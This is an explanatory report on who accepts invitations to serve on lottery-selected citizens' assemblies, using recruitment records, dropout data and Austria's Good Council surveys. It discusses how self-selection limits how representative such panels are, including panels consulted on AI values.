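# Who agrees to serve on lottery-selected panels, and what that means for public input on AI values

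## How a lottery panel is chosen and where volunteering enters

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who spend several days learning about and discussing a public question and then write recommendations, usually for a government. Choosing people for a public role by lottery is called sortition. Ancient Athenians filled public duties this way. The modern practice dates to the 1970s, with the first citizens' juries in the United States and the first "planning cells" in Germany. Assemblies, juries and planning cells are all lottery panels, which are groups formed through random invitations to deliberate on a public question. Scholars usually classify them as "mini-publics".

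Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that more than 40 organisations run lottery panels, in over 25 countries, and they credit two Irish assemblies with leading to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. More recently, public bodies have put questions about artificial intelligence (AI) to lottery panels, and companies that build AI models have begun to ask members of the public how those models should behave.

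The lottery decides only who receives an invitation letter. Recipients then choose whether to volunteer, and most decline or never answer. This matters because much of a panel's standing comes from the idea that its members could have been anybody.

### From the register to the room

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied 282 deliberative processes from 1986 to 2019 for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In 59% of them, the organisers drew lots twice, once to decide whom to invite and again to pick the panel from those who said yes. Another 22% used a single stage, usually with a polling company directly recruiting a group to match the population.

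Organisers make the first draw from population registers, electoral rolls, postal address files or machine-generated telephone numbers, all of which leave some people out before anyone is asked to volunteer. An electoral roll omits residents who cannot vote or have not registered, and an address file omits people with no fixed address.

The number of letters organisers need to send depends on the acceptance rate, which is the share of invited people who say they are willing and available to serve. These people form the pool. In an example from FIDE's *Organising a Democratic Lottery*, a 2022 manual from a Brussels non-profit, organisers want a pool of 400 for 40 seats. If they expect 5% of people to accept, they must send 400 / 0.05 = 8,000 letters.

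Bürgerrat Demokratie's *How sortition works* describes how the draw worked in practice for Germany's 2019 citizens' assembly on democracy. The organisers wanted 160 members and assumed that 3% of those invited would accept, so they aimed to invite 5,333 people. They deliberately chose a low estimate so that more people would accept than there were seats. They drew municipalities at random within each federal state and size class, then asked the local registration offices to draw residents. They also capped invitations at 2% of a municipality's population so that a family or a circle of friends would not represent a whole state. Some municipalities never sent their data, and 4,362 people in 76 municipalities received invitations.

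The letter introduces the issue and the institution behind the panel, gives the dates and explains what members will have to do. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies and publishes a guide to running them, recommends that the most senior person available sign it, such as a president or a city council leader. The letter comes with a reply form, on paper or online, that collects traits the register does not hold. Gender, age and place of residence are standard, along with an indicator of social class, such as education or type of job. Some organisers add a question about opinions. Climate Assembly UK asked people in 2020 how concerned they were about climate change, while the French climate convention of 2019–20 used only demographic traits.

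The second draw selects the panel from the pool. Organisers first set quotas, which are lower and upper limits on how many panel members may have a given trait. In an example from Flanigan and colleagues, a 40-person panel must contain between 19 and 21 women. Software then randomly draws a panel that meets every quota. Constraining the draw in this way, so that the panel matches the population on chosen traits, is called stratification.

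Some of the people drawn will not attend. FIDE tells organisers to draw at least 10% more people than they need, or at least 110 for a panel of 100, because nobody can join once the meetings have begun. Other organisers select a duplicate panel and pay its members to come on the first day, according to *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025).

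### Where people select themselves

An invited person has to open the letter, reply, commit to the dates, turn up and stay until the final vote. People can drop out at any of these steps.

Invitees start to select themselves when they decide whether to open the envelope. DemocracyNext's guide suggests printing the registration deadline on the outside. It also says that an official look helps in some countries but does harm in others, where a more cheerful design works better. If that is right, people who distrust the state may drop out at this first step. On this point, the guide draws on practitioners' experience and gives no measurements.

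Replying to the invitation should take no more than ten minutes, by FIDE's standard, but it also takes some confidence. DemocracyNext wants the enclosed question-and-answer sheet to cover what to wear and to stress that members need no special qualifications, which suggests organisers think such worries put people off. If the letter goes to an address rather than a named person, the household may also have to decide who answers, and that choice isn't made by lottery.

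Committing to the dates looks like the biggest obstacle. The average process in the OECD's collection took 3.7 full days of meetings, spread over 6.6 weeks. DemocracyNext asks for at least four days and says many national assemblies take 15 to 25. FIDE notes that most assemblies meet at weekends. Someone who works on Saturdays or looks after a parent may have to decline even if they are keenly interested in the question. Money would help some of them, but Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that 43% of the 172 cases for which they had data offered no remuneration.

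People decide for themselves whether to volunteer, so the pool already differs from the population before the second draw. This difference is called self-selection. DemocracyNext lists young people, rural residents, people of lower socio-economic status and ethnic minorities among those who accept invitations less often.

After a panel is drawn to meet its quotas, some members never turn up or leave early. Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies, 3 in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at disproportionately high rates, and the pattern largely held in both countries. The researchers attribute this to mishaps such as illness, childcare that falls through or a last-minute shift, which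 people with fewer resources find harder to absorb. This explanation is plausible, but the dropout rates alone cannot confirm it. Several of the groups that volunteer least are also more likely to drop out between the draw and the first day.

### Two promises

Advocates of the method promise, in the words of an OECD toolbox, that the lottery convenes a "broadly representative group of people" and that "everybody has an equal chance of being selected by lot".

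Each promise has its own argument behind it. When a panel's members resemble the population in their traits, this is called descriptive representation. The argument for it is that such a panel can stand in for a public that has no time to deliberate, so its conclusions after four days are a fair guess at what everybody would conclude if they had the time. Equal chances matter because a seat on the panel is a small share of political influence, and a fair lottery gives nobody a better claim to it than anybody else. Flanigan and colleagues quote the theorist Engelstad, who calls this equality the "strongest normative argument in favour of sortition".

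If everyone who got a letter accepted, a plain draw would keep both promises, apart from chance variation. The promises conflict when some groups are more willing to accept than others. Suppose half the adults in a town have a degree, and the organisers of a 40-seat panel send 5,000 letters to graduates and 5,000 to everyone else. Of those invited, 6% of the graduates accept but only 2% of the others.

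| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Volunteers in the pool | 300 | 100 |
| Expected seats in a plain lottery | 30 | 10 |
| Chance for each volunteer | 10% | 10% |
| Seats under quotas | 20 | 20 |
| Chance for each volunteer | 6.7% | 20% |

A plain lottery gives every volunteer the same selection probability (the chance that a given member of the pool gets a seat), but it produces a panel with three graduates for every non-graduate. Quotas make the panel match the town, but a volunteer without a degree is then three times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer with one. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that when the pool is skewed, no selection algorithm can both treat all volunteers alike and produce a representative panel. Organisers generally put representativeness first, and the better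 algorithms then make the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė word the promise of equality more carefully than the toolbox does, saying that nearly every person has an equal chance of being *invited*. Organisers can come close to keeping that promise, but it is much weaker than the toolbox's.

The resemblance is also more limited than it looks. In the invented town, 98 of every 100 non-graduates who got a letter did not accept. The education quota ensures that 20 non-graduates sit on the panel, but it cannot show whether they think like the non-graduates who did not accept.

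### Neither a jury nor a poll

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė argue that people trust random draws partly because they know them from jury service. But jurors have a duty to attend, while members of a citizens' assembly choose to take part. The U.S. *Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968* provided for juries "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community" and gave citizens "an obligation to serve as jurors when summoned". Anyone who ignores a federal summons without good cause risks a fine of up to $1,000, up to three days in prison, community service or some combination of these, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Attendance Obligation*. According to the British government's page *Jury service*, people have seven days to respond and risk a fine of up to £1,000. Courts do excuse people who have a reason not to serve, so a jury isn't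 a perfect sample either.

Answering an opinion poll is voluntary, like serving on a lottery panel, but takes far less effort. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a survey sent to 19,860 American addresses. The first envelope held two $1 bills, visible from the outside. Households that didn't respond later got a paper questionnaire, a single folded sheet, with a visible $5 bill, and everyone who answered received another $10. After nearly five months, 5,511 people had answered, a response rate of 30%.

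Pollsters still face this problem. Many polls draw on standing groups of people who have agreed to answer surveys regularly. In one such survey, Pew Research Center (2025) heard from 94% of the members it approached, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who never joined the group or later left it, was 3%. A low response rate does not prove a result wrong. Pew Research Center concluded in 2017, when its telephone polls had response rates of around 9%, that the response rate is "an unreliable indicator of bias". The main concern is non-response bias, the error that arises because those who take part differ from those who do not. A panel with a tiny acceptance rate could in principle have little non-response bias, if willingness to serve were unrelated to opinions on the question.

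Still, a lottery panel is harder to balance than a poll, for two reasons. First, a panel that takes two weekends shuts out people who could spare only a few minutes for a questionnaire. Second, pollsters can correct a lopsided sample afterwards by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented people for more. Pew weighted its 2026 survey on age, education, race, region and several other traits, including turnout and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Organisers can't weight people's contributions to a discussion this way, so they have to balance the panel beforehand, through the second draw, and with perhaps 40 or 100 people instead of 5,511.

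### Two kinds of AI value input

An AI value input is a public judgement about how AI should behave or be governed, collected for a government or an AI developer to use.

Some lottery panels advise a government. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington State, on how the county government should use AI. Forty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Officials can follow or ignore such advice, and they answer to voters either way.

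The other kind is principles meant to shape how a model behaves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, keeps a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it covers both background values and explicit rules, and the company uses it as a shared framework for training and evaluation. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

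Representation is harder to define for a widely used AI model than for a county. Snohomish County has a definite population, a census to set quotas by, and elections in which residents who dislike the result can say so. The model has users in many countries, with no common register to draw from, and its rules for handling questions on religion or medicine affect people who have no vote on who runs the company. The legitimacy of consulting the public therefore depends more on the claim that the people consulted resemble it, because there are fewer other sources of legitimacy.

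In a more ambitious proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that a citizens' assembly "representative of humanity's diversity", independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. This assembly would deal with governance rather than how a model behaves, but it would not report to a single government or have a single electorate behind it.

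A panel's answers to value questions also can't be checked against a later result, as an election poll can. If the people who volunteer to discuss AI trust institutions or like technology more than their neighbours do, no later count will show how far their principles differ from everybody else's. When only a few people in every hundred accept the invitation, it is therefore unclear whose values the panel expresses.

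## Acceptance rates in recruitment records

Organizers of lottery panels have to count invitations and replies, so recruitment records are the most plentiful evidence on how many people agree to serve. In recent national assemblies, between 1% and 15% of those invited have accepted.

The organisers of Germany's 2019 assembly on democracy had assumed that 3% of the people they invited would accept. Bürgerrat Demokratie's *Losverfahren*, a set of slides on the draw, lists 250 acceptances from 4,362 invitations, or 5.7%. In 2023 the president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, invited 19,327 people to the parliament's own assembly on food policy, and 2,220 (11.5%) volunteered, according to *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023). Austria's Good Council, a 2024 panel that gave away part of an heiress's fortune, had an acceptance rate of 14.2%.

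Norway's first national panel, on sustainable consumption, had a much lower acceptance rate. According to the Norwegian government's website (Regjeringen, 2024), organisers texted 40,000 randomly chosen adults and 492 signed up, or 1.2%. Two members of the Dutch parliament followed that country's climate assembly. Their final report, *Eindverslag van de rapporteurs Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* (de Groot and Koekkoek, 2025), records 4,000 volunteers from 70,000 people, which works out at 5.7%.

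Two older cases that come up often in the literature are British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform and Belgium's G1000, a one-day national gathering that a group of citizens organised in 2011, while the country had no effective government. Lubensky and Carson (2013), in *choose me*, give the counts for the British Columbia assembly. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, covers the G1000 and a smaller climate panel in the Belgian province of Luxembourg.

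| Panel | Invited | Accepted | Seats | Attendance | Time asked for, and pay where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, electoral reform, 2004 | 23,034 | 1,715 (7.4%) | 158 | 63%, but at selection meetings | – |
| Dutch Civic Forum, electoral reform, 2006 | – | 6.2% or 8%, depending on the account | – | 52% | – |
| Belgium, G1000, 2011 | – | 3.0% | 1,000 | 704 (70%) | 1 day, unpaid |
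| Luxembourg province, climate, 2015 | 2,500 | 75 (3.0%) | – | 45 took part | 3 weekends, no pay announced |
| Germany, democracy, 2019 | 4,362 | 250 (5.7%) | 160 | 157 at the final vote (98%) | 4 days |
| Germany, nutrition, 2023–24 | 19,327 | 2,220 (11.5%) | 160 | 111 for the whole last weekend (71% of the 157 on the starting list) | 3 weekends and 6 online evenings |
| Norway, consumption, 2024–25 | 40,000 | 492 (1.2%) | 66 | 54 met (82%) | – |
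| Netherlands, climate, 2025 | 70,000 | 4,000 (5.7%) | 175 | – | 11 days |

A dash means that these records do not give the figure.

### Where the higher figures come from

An article in The Conversation gives much higher acceptance rates, from 4% for large and onerous assemblies to 30% in a couple of exceptional cases, with an average of 15%. It attributes these numbers to a 2017 study in the *European Journal of Political Research*. Jacquet's paper fits that description, but the preprint contains neither the 4% nor the 15%. Jacquet's lowest figure is 1%, for the American initiatives AmericaSpeaks and CaliforniaSpeaks, and the highest is 30%, for the Australian Citizens' Parliament. Jacquet calculates no average, and an average would not mean much, because several of the entries are themselves averages and researchers calculated them in "largely diverging ways".

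The high entries are mostly local juries and Deliberative Polls. Eleven Spanish citizens' juries averaged 29.7%, with large differences among them, and British juries usually got about 20%. Deliberative Polls also got around 20%, but they start with an ordinary opinion survey and then invite people who answered it to a weekend of discussion. Suppose 30% of the people approached answer the survey, and 20% of those come to the weekend. The organisers can truthfully report 20%, although only 6% of the people they first approached took part. Deliberative Polls also usually pay participants. The British figure dates from 1994 and the Deliberative Poll figure from 1998, so neither is strong evidence of how many people would accept an invitation by letter now.

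Of Jacquet's cases, the three assemblies on electoral reform, in British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario, are most like the recent national assemblies. Their acceptance rates were 7.4%, 6.2% and 5.7%, about the same as in the Dutch climate assembly and the 2019 German assembly, so there is little sign here that acceptance has collapsed. The 15% figure seems high mainly because it combines different kinds of panel and different ways of counting.

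### One recruitment, several rates

British Columbia's records are detailed enough to show how much the counting matters. The organisers began with 200 names from each of 79 electoral districts, found that most districts had produced too few replies, and ended up sending 23,034 letters. They got 1,715 replies:

1,715 / 23,034 = 7.4%

But these people had only registered interest in a selection meeting. The organisers asked 1,441 of them to one, taking at most ten men and ten women from each district. At the meetings, people learned more about the task and had to confirm that they were eligible and would commit to it. Of the 964 who came, 50 declined at that point, which left 914:

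914 / 23,034 = 4.0%

If acceptance means being both willing and available, 4.0% is the better figure, though it is slightly too low because the other 274 people who replied never got the chance to confirm. If they had confirmed at the same rate as the 1,441 who did get the chance (914 / 1,441 = 63%), the pool would have been about 1,088 people and the rate 4.7%.

This calculation also casts doubt on the turnout figure cited for British Columbia. Scholars report that 7% accepted and 63% of those selected turned up. The 63% matches the share who confirmed at the selection meetings, so it probably does not measure attendance at the assembly itself. The 52% for the Dutch Civic Forum may have a similar origin.

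Even the acceptance rates for Jacquet's three Belgian cases, all about 3%, aren't quite comparable. A footnote defines the rate as the number of people who showed up divided by the number contacted. That definition fits the G100, a weekend gathering in the municipality of Grez-Doiceau, where volunteers rang 115 random numbers and three people came (2.6%). The other 44 participants came through friends, family or advertising. But in Luxembourg province, the 3.0% refers to the 75 people who volunteered, of whom only 45 took part (1.8% of those invited). The 3.0% for the G1000 also refers to people who agreed to come. If 70% of them came, about 2% of those contacted took part.

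Other differences are harder to see in the records. Some organisers write to named people and others to households. If 10,000 letters go to addresses with two adults each and 500 people volunteer, the rate is 5% per letter but 2.5% per adult. Some letters go to people who have moved or died, so an organiser who excludes returned mail from the count will report a higher rate for the same recruitment.

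Organisers can also lower their acceptance rate by seeking a better mix of volunteers. Climate Assembly UK sent 20% of its 30,000 letters to people in the lowest-income postcodes, according to The Conversation. If people there accept less often, as organisers generally expect, those letters brought in fewer volunteers than the same number sent elsewhere, but the assembly needed those volunteers more. For the Dutch climate assembly, the ministerial decree *Besluit van de Minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2024), published in the official gazette, Staatscourant, allowed extra recruitment if the replies were not diverse enough. Anyone who joins that way adds to the number of volunteers but not necessarily to the number of invitations.

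### Who comes and who stays

Attendance rates vary just as much with how they are counted. *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation* (Sack, Freier and colleagues, 2024), the official evaluation of the Bundestag's nutrition assembly, uses a list of 157 members as its baseline. Of these, 146 attended all of the first weekend in person, 132 the second and 111 the third, which gives a dropout rate of 29%. Dropout rates in other German panels ranged from 2% to 26%.

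However, the evaluators counted only people who stayed for the entire weekend, and the last weekend coincided with a train drivers' strike. They found that 103 people (66%) attended all three weekends in full and 152 (97%) attended at least one. An organiser could report any of these figures as attendance. The list of 157 already included replacements for people who had withdrawn after the draw, so the 29% leaves out the earliest dropouts.

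Dropout did not change the panel much. People with low formal education made up 23% of the starting list and 23% of those at the last weekend. In the North American assemblies that Assos and colleagues studied, by contrast, people with the least education were among the most likely to drop out. This panel's gap between women and men did widen, from about four percentage points to ten. Members from Baden-Württemberg, in the far south-west, also became less common before the strike, and several members named the long journey to Berlin as an obstacle.

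Bürgerrat Demokratie's *Ergebnis-Übersicht* (2019) reports that 157 of the 160 members of the 2019 assembly on democracy were at the final vote and the other three were ill. That assembly met for only four days, all in September, while the nutrition assembly ran from September to January. In Norway, organisers drew lots for 66 places and 54 people met, according to Regjeringen's *Nasjonalt folkepanel om bærekraftig forbruk av varer* (2025). The gap may not all be dropout, because the organisers may have drawn spare members on purpose, as FIDE recommends.

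### Length, topic, sponsor and pay

Practitioners told Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė that whether people respond depends on how much time a panel takes, how much they care about the issue, which level of government is asking, who signs the invitation and how it arrives. These explanations are plausible, but the records give only patchy support for them.

Longer panels did not have lower acceptance rates in these examples. In Belgium, panels lasting a single day, a weekend and three weekends all had rates of about 3%. The Dutch climate assembly, planned as eleven days over six months according to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, had the same 5.7% rate as the four-day German assembly. The nutrition assembly, which involved three weekends and six online evenings according to the Bundestag, had the highest rate in the table.

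That assembly also had an everyday topic, food, which Sack and colleagues believe appealed to many different social groups. But it had a parliament's backing too, which the 2019 assembly lacked. Because both the topic and the sponsor differed, we can't attribute the doubling of the rate from 5.7% to 11.5% to either one.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, relying on earlier work by Chwalisz, argue that a commitment from public decision-makers is a key reason for high response and low dropout. The Belgian figures don't fit this very well. Acceptance was much the same for the G1000 and the G100, which citizens' groups ran, as for the climate panel, which a provincial government ran. The Norwegian panel has the lowest acceptance rate, even though a government minister initiated it and was due to receive its recommendations.

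The Norwegian and Dutch governments both recruited in the autumn of 2024 for panels on closely related subjects. The Dutch panel was asked how the country could eat, use things and travel in ways that are better for the climate. The Dutch acceptance rate was nearly five times the Norwegian one. An obvious possible explanation is Norway's use of a text message, which is easy to ignore or mistake for a scam. But the countries also differ in their politics, press coverage and experience of such panels, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from that of the text message.

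The effect of pay is the hardest of the four to judge from records. The three Belgian panels offered no pay when they recruited, though the climate panel did pay its members and announced this only after they had joined. Deliberative Polls usually pay and report acceptance rates near 20%, but those rates may leave out everyone who ignored the initial survey. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that most unpaid panels are local. Local panels may attract more volunteers for other reasons, such as a shorter journey or a more familiar problem, so a simple comparison of paid and unpaid panels could make pay look useless or harmful even if it helps. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė draw no firm conclusion about the effect of pay from their data, which lack response rates for different groups.

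These features tend to occur together. A national government that wants eleven days of people's time is also likely to spend more on recruitment, send an official letter and attract news coverage. Organisers who expect a poor response may offer more money, which would link higher pay to lower acceptance. Organisers with low acceptance rates may not publish them.

Rates can also vary within a single recruitment. In the 2019 German assembly, 31 of 855 people (3.6%) accepted in nine municipalities of 5,000 to 20,000 residents. In Friesenheim, a municipality of that size, 11 of 116 (9.5%) accepted. Chance may explain this result, which the organisers' slides call the riddle of Friesenheim. At the national rate of 5.7%, 116 invitations would bring in six or seven people on average, and eleven or more about 7% of the time. With 76 municipalities in the sample, a few results like this are to be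 expected.

### How much room a low rate leaves

The acceptance rate limits how far volunteers' views can differ from the views of everyone invited. Suppose 5.7% of the people invited volunteered, and 60% of those volunteers hold some view. The view's true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 3%, if nobody else holds it, to about 98%, if everybody else does. At the nutrition assembly's 11.5%, the limits are 7% and 95%. Even at Jacquet's maximum of 30%, they are 18% and 88%. Organisers work hard to turn a poor rate into a good one, but doing so hardly narrows the range.

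How wrong the pool actually is depends on something the records do not contain. Let *r* be the acceptance rate, *p* the share of volunteers who hold the view and *q* the share among everyone else who was invited. The error from taking the volunteers as typical is then

(1 − *r*) × (*p* − *q*)

If *p* is 60% and *q* is 40%, the error is 20 percentage points at Norway's acceptance rate, 19 at the Dutch rate and 18 at the nutrition assembly's. If *p* and *q* are equal, there is no error at any acceptance rate. The error depends almost entirely on *q*, which organisers do not know because the people it describes did not reply.

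How well quotas can correct an unrepresentative pool depends more on the number of volunteers per seat than on the acceptance rate, and organisers can raise that number by sending more letters. Norway's 1.2% acceptance rate produced more than seven volunteers per seat, while the 2019 German assembly's 5.7% produced fewer than two. Bürgerrat Demokratie acknowledges that highly educated people tend to be over-represented even in lotteries, and with so few volunteers, the organisers could do little to correct for this. Graduates made up 35% of the panel against a target of 18%, and people with only the lowest school-leaving certificate made up 7% against a target of 30%.

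Under the Bundestag's guide to the draw, *So funktioniert die Auslosung*, groups that respond less often, such as people without an academic background, had to receive enough invitations to take part, as far as possible, in proportion to their share of the population. The Bundestag's nutrition assembly had almost 14 volunteers per seat, and its share of people with low formal education matched the population's. But when Sack and colleagues surveyed the members, 29% of the 94 who answered the question about political leaning placed themselves on the left, compared with 20% of the public.

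## What surveys and interviews show about who accepts and who declines

Recruitment records show how many people volunteered, but not how the volunteers differ from everyone else. Researchers have tried to find out by surveying both volunteers and the public, and in a few cases by interviewing people who declined. The most detailed surveys come from Austria's Good Council, which had the highest acceptance rate of the recent national panels.

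### Who volunteered for the Good Council

In January 2024 the activist Marlene Engelhorn, who had inherited tens of millions of euros, announced that a group of strangers would give away 25 million of them. The group, called the Good Council, would discuss the distribution of wealth in Austria and then decide who should get the money. It had no link to the government or parliament.

*Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) describes how the organisers picked 10,000 residents aged 16 and over at random from the central population register and wrote to them. Of these, 1,424 registered online or by phone. Members received 1,200 euros for each of six weekends, twelve times what the Austrian government's climate assembly had paid. The organisers also provided interpreters and childcare, and the launch made international news. Few panels have given people more reasons to accept, but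 those who registered were still far from representative of Austria's population.

Haselmayer divided each group's share of the registrants by its share of the population, so a ratio of 1 means a group registered in proportion to its size. Multiplying the ratio by the overall acceptance rate of 14.2% gives an estimate of the group's acceptance rate, because a random draw of 10,000 people includes each group roughly in proportion to its size.

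| | Population | Registrants | Ratio | Estimated acceptance rate | Final 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 16% | 35% | 2.27 | 32% | 18% |
| Compulsory schooling only | 24% | 9% | 0.38 | 5% | 20% |
| Aged 30–44 | 24% | 35% | 1.46 | 21% | 26% |
| Aged 60 and over | 31% | 19% | 0.60 | 9% | 30% |
| Highest income quarter | 25% | 35% | 1.40 | 20% | 24% |
| Lowest income quarter | 25% | 15% | 0.60 | 9% | 24% |
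| Sees wealth distribution as unfair | 75% | 87% | 1.15 | 16% | 76% |
| Sees wealth distribution as fair | 25% | 13% | 0.55 | 8% | 24% |

Among people who got a letter, graduates were about six times as likely to register as those with only compulsory schooling. Women and men registered equally often, and unemployed people were slightly overrepresented among those who registered (a ratio of 1.14). City dwellers (1.23) registered more often than rural residents (0.82). Each ratio covers only one trait, but traits overlap. If older people have less schooling, for example, the low ratio for the over-60s may partly reflect education.

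The last row helps estimate the opinions of people who did not volunteer, which recruitment records lack. If 25% of the population and 13% of the volunteers think the distribution of wealth is fair, then about 27% of the people who did not volunteer must think so. Treating the volunteers as typical of the population would understate the share who hold this opinion by about 12 percentage points. The 25% comes from a 2022 survey of 2,000 people, so it is only as accurate as that survey.

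The organisers made this opinion one of their nine quota traits, alongside gender, age, education, employment, region, urbanisation, place of birth and income. Across the 35 categories of these traits, the final 50 members differed from the population by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The largest gap was four points, for compulsory schooling. Such a close match was possible because the pool was large. Even the 126 registrants with only compulsory schooling could have filled the Council twice. Ten of them got seats, compared with nine of the 502 graduates. Haselmayer oversaw the draw, and Engelhorn paid for the data.

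### What the volunteers wanted

In the week before the first meeting, Haselmayer asked just over 300 volunteers how important five possible motives were to them. Almost all cared about the topic, more than 90% wanted to contribute their own ideas, and about seven in ten wanted new experiences. A duty to honour the selection mattered to 86% of members but only 58% of the volunteers who had not won a seat, which is unsurprising because only the members had been selected.

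Pay came last among the motives. It was important to 42% of members and 29% of the volunteers who were not selected, though Haselmayer notes that people may play down a motive that seems less noble. Pay mattered more to some of the people panels struggle to attract. Haselmayer estimates that 8% of those who were neither working nor retired would say pay did not matter at all, compared with 22% of employed people and 34% of pensioners. Among the volunteers least interested in politics, 40% would call pay somewhat important, twice the share among the most interested. The topic mattered more to the most politically interested, 83% of whom would call it very important, compared with 37% of the least interested.

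Among volunteers, an estimated 57% of women and people of diverse gender thought it very important to bring in their own ideas, compared with 45% of men. They also felt a stronger sense of duty (32% against 20%), as did parents compared with people without children at home. The share who found new experiences very important fell from 50% among the youngest volunteers to 16% among the oldest.

Haselmayer suggests that organisers could use these differences to tailor their invitations. That might work, but the survey covered only people who had already said yes. The prospect of new experiences may appeal to young volunteers but not to young people who threw the letter away. The survey also can't show how many people would have come for 100 euros a weekend, because the organisers offered everyone the same 1,200 euros.

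### Volunteering or deliberating?

If the members of a panel on wealth favour a wealth tax more than the public does, the discussions may have persuaded them, or people who already liked the idea may have been keener to join. Comparing the panel with the public cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, solved this by adding a third group, the volunteers who did not get a seat. They surveyed the members, 305 of these undrawn volunteers and 1,002 other residents of Austria. Members and undrawn volunteers had all wanted to take part, and the lottery decided who did. A difference between them after the last meeting should therefore come from deliberating. The undrawn volunteers and the public both stayed at home, so a difference between those two groups should come from who volunteers. The two effects add up to the whole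 gap between members and the public:

(members − public) = (members − undrawn volunteers) + (undrawn volunteers − public)

Because the quotas gave some volunteers a better chance of being selected than others, the researchers adjusted their comparisons for the quota traits, including whether people saw the distribution of wealth as fair. All the outcomes below are scored from 0 to 1, and an asterisk marks a difference that would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

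| | Effect of volunteering | Effect of deliberating | Members compared with public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political participation | 0.107* | −0.105* | 0.026 |
| Political efficacy | 0.017 | −0.052* | −0.032 |
| Knows the richest 1%'s share of wealth | 0.050 | 0.306* | 0.350* |
| Wants a more equal distribution | 0.101* | 0.034 | 0.202* |
| Supports wealth and inheritance taxes | 0.106* | 0.000 | 0.138* |
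| Agrees with own group's favourite tax design | 0.106* | 0.407* | 0.538* |

The first two columns do not add up exactly to the third, because the researchers estimated each comparison separately.

The row on taxes shows why it matters to include the volunteers who were not drawn. A person scores 1 for supporting both taxes, 0.5 for supporting one and 0 for opposing both. The public averaged 0.76 and the undrawn volunteers 0.93. Part of that gap is associated with differences in education, age and the other traits, but 0.106 remains after adjusting for them. Deliberation had no measurable further effect. Someone who compared only members with the public would have found a gap of 0.138 and could easily have attributed it to the meetings.

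The Council had a quota for opinions on fairness, and its members matched the public almost perfectly on that question, but they still supported these taxes more than the public did. The fairness quota evidently did not balance members' views on the taxes, even though the two opinions are closely related.

Deliberating did have other effects. Just over 40% of members could identify the correct range for the richest 1%'s share of wealth, compared with about 15% of the volunteers who were not drawn. Members also converged on a tax design, with 87% of the 39 who answered choosing a wealth tax that would exempt the first million euros. The Council's website had already presented that exemption, and members discussed it repeatedly, so their agreement may partly reflect what the organisers showed them.

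Disslbacher and colleagues also measured political participation by counting five activities, such as signing petitions and demonstrating. The volunteers reported about half an activity more than the public. The paper concludes that the Council's participants were more politically engaged than the general population, but its estimate for the members does not support this. The gap between members and the public is 0.026 activities, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier survey found that members were already less active before the first meeting than the volunteers who were not drawn, so deliberating probably did not make them less active. But only 36 members answered these questions, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a gap as large as the volunteers'.

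This design also involves a second round of self-selection. Of the 1,374 volunteers who missed out on a seat, only 305 agreed to take part in the research, and they became the comparison group. Graduates made up 16% of the population, 35% of the registrants and 47% of these 305. The share with only compulsory schooling fell from 24% to 9% to 5% across the same three groups. The researchers can adjust for education, but perhaps not for whatever else makes someone agree to be studied. If the 305 were more engaged than the other undrawn volunteers, the figures overstate the effect of volunteering. The public sample was not random, and if its members were more engaged than people who avoid surveys, the figures understate the effect.

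### Political interest and climate opinions elsewhere

The Good Council had a rich sponsor and a topic that divides left from right, which made it an unusual panel. Volunteers for more ordinary panels also differ from the public in ways that demographic quotas miss. In *Reconsidering Diversity*, Talukder and Paulis compared survey answers from panel members and the general population in Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Poland. Members were more interested in politics than the general population, regardless of their social background.

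An education quota therefore can't prevent an excess of politically interested members, because organisers can fill every seat reserved for non-graduates with people who follow politics. Talukder and Paulis also found that politically engaged people had different views on the topics the panels discussed, so this excess can affect the recommendations.

Self-selection can also affect research on how panels change participants. Paulis and Pospieszna found that deliberation increased participants' interest in politics and their sense of what they knew, but that dissatisfied and radical participants did not change more or less than the others. They suggest this may be because panels tend to recruit people who are already engaged. People who distrust politics but agree to join a panel may not be typical of others who distrust it.

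Sweden's first two national panels used different quotas. The Swedish Food Agency's 2023 panel had around sixty members, and its organisers balanced it on gender, education, age, place of residence and type of municipality, according to Digidem Lab's *The Swedish Food Agency organises the first Swedish citizens' assembly!* The later climate assembly added quotas for voting intention and for how worried people were about the climate. It also paid a larger allowance, which Mehr Demokratie's *Come to an agreement!* gives as 8,000 kronor, or about 715 euros.

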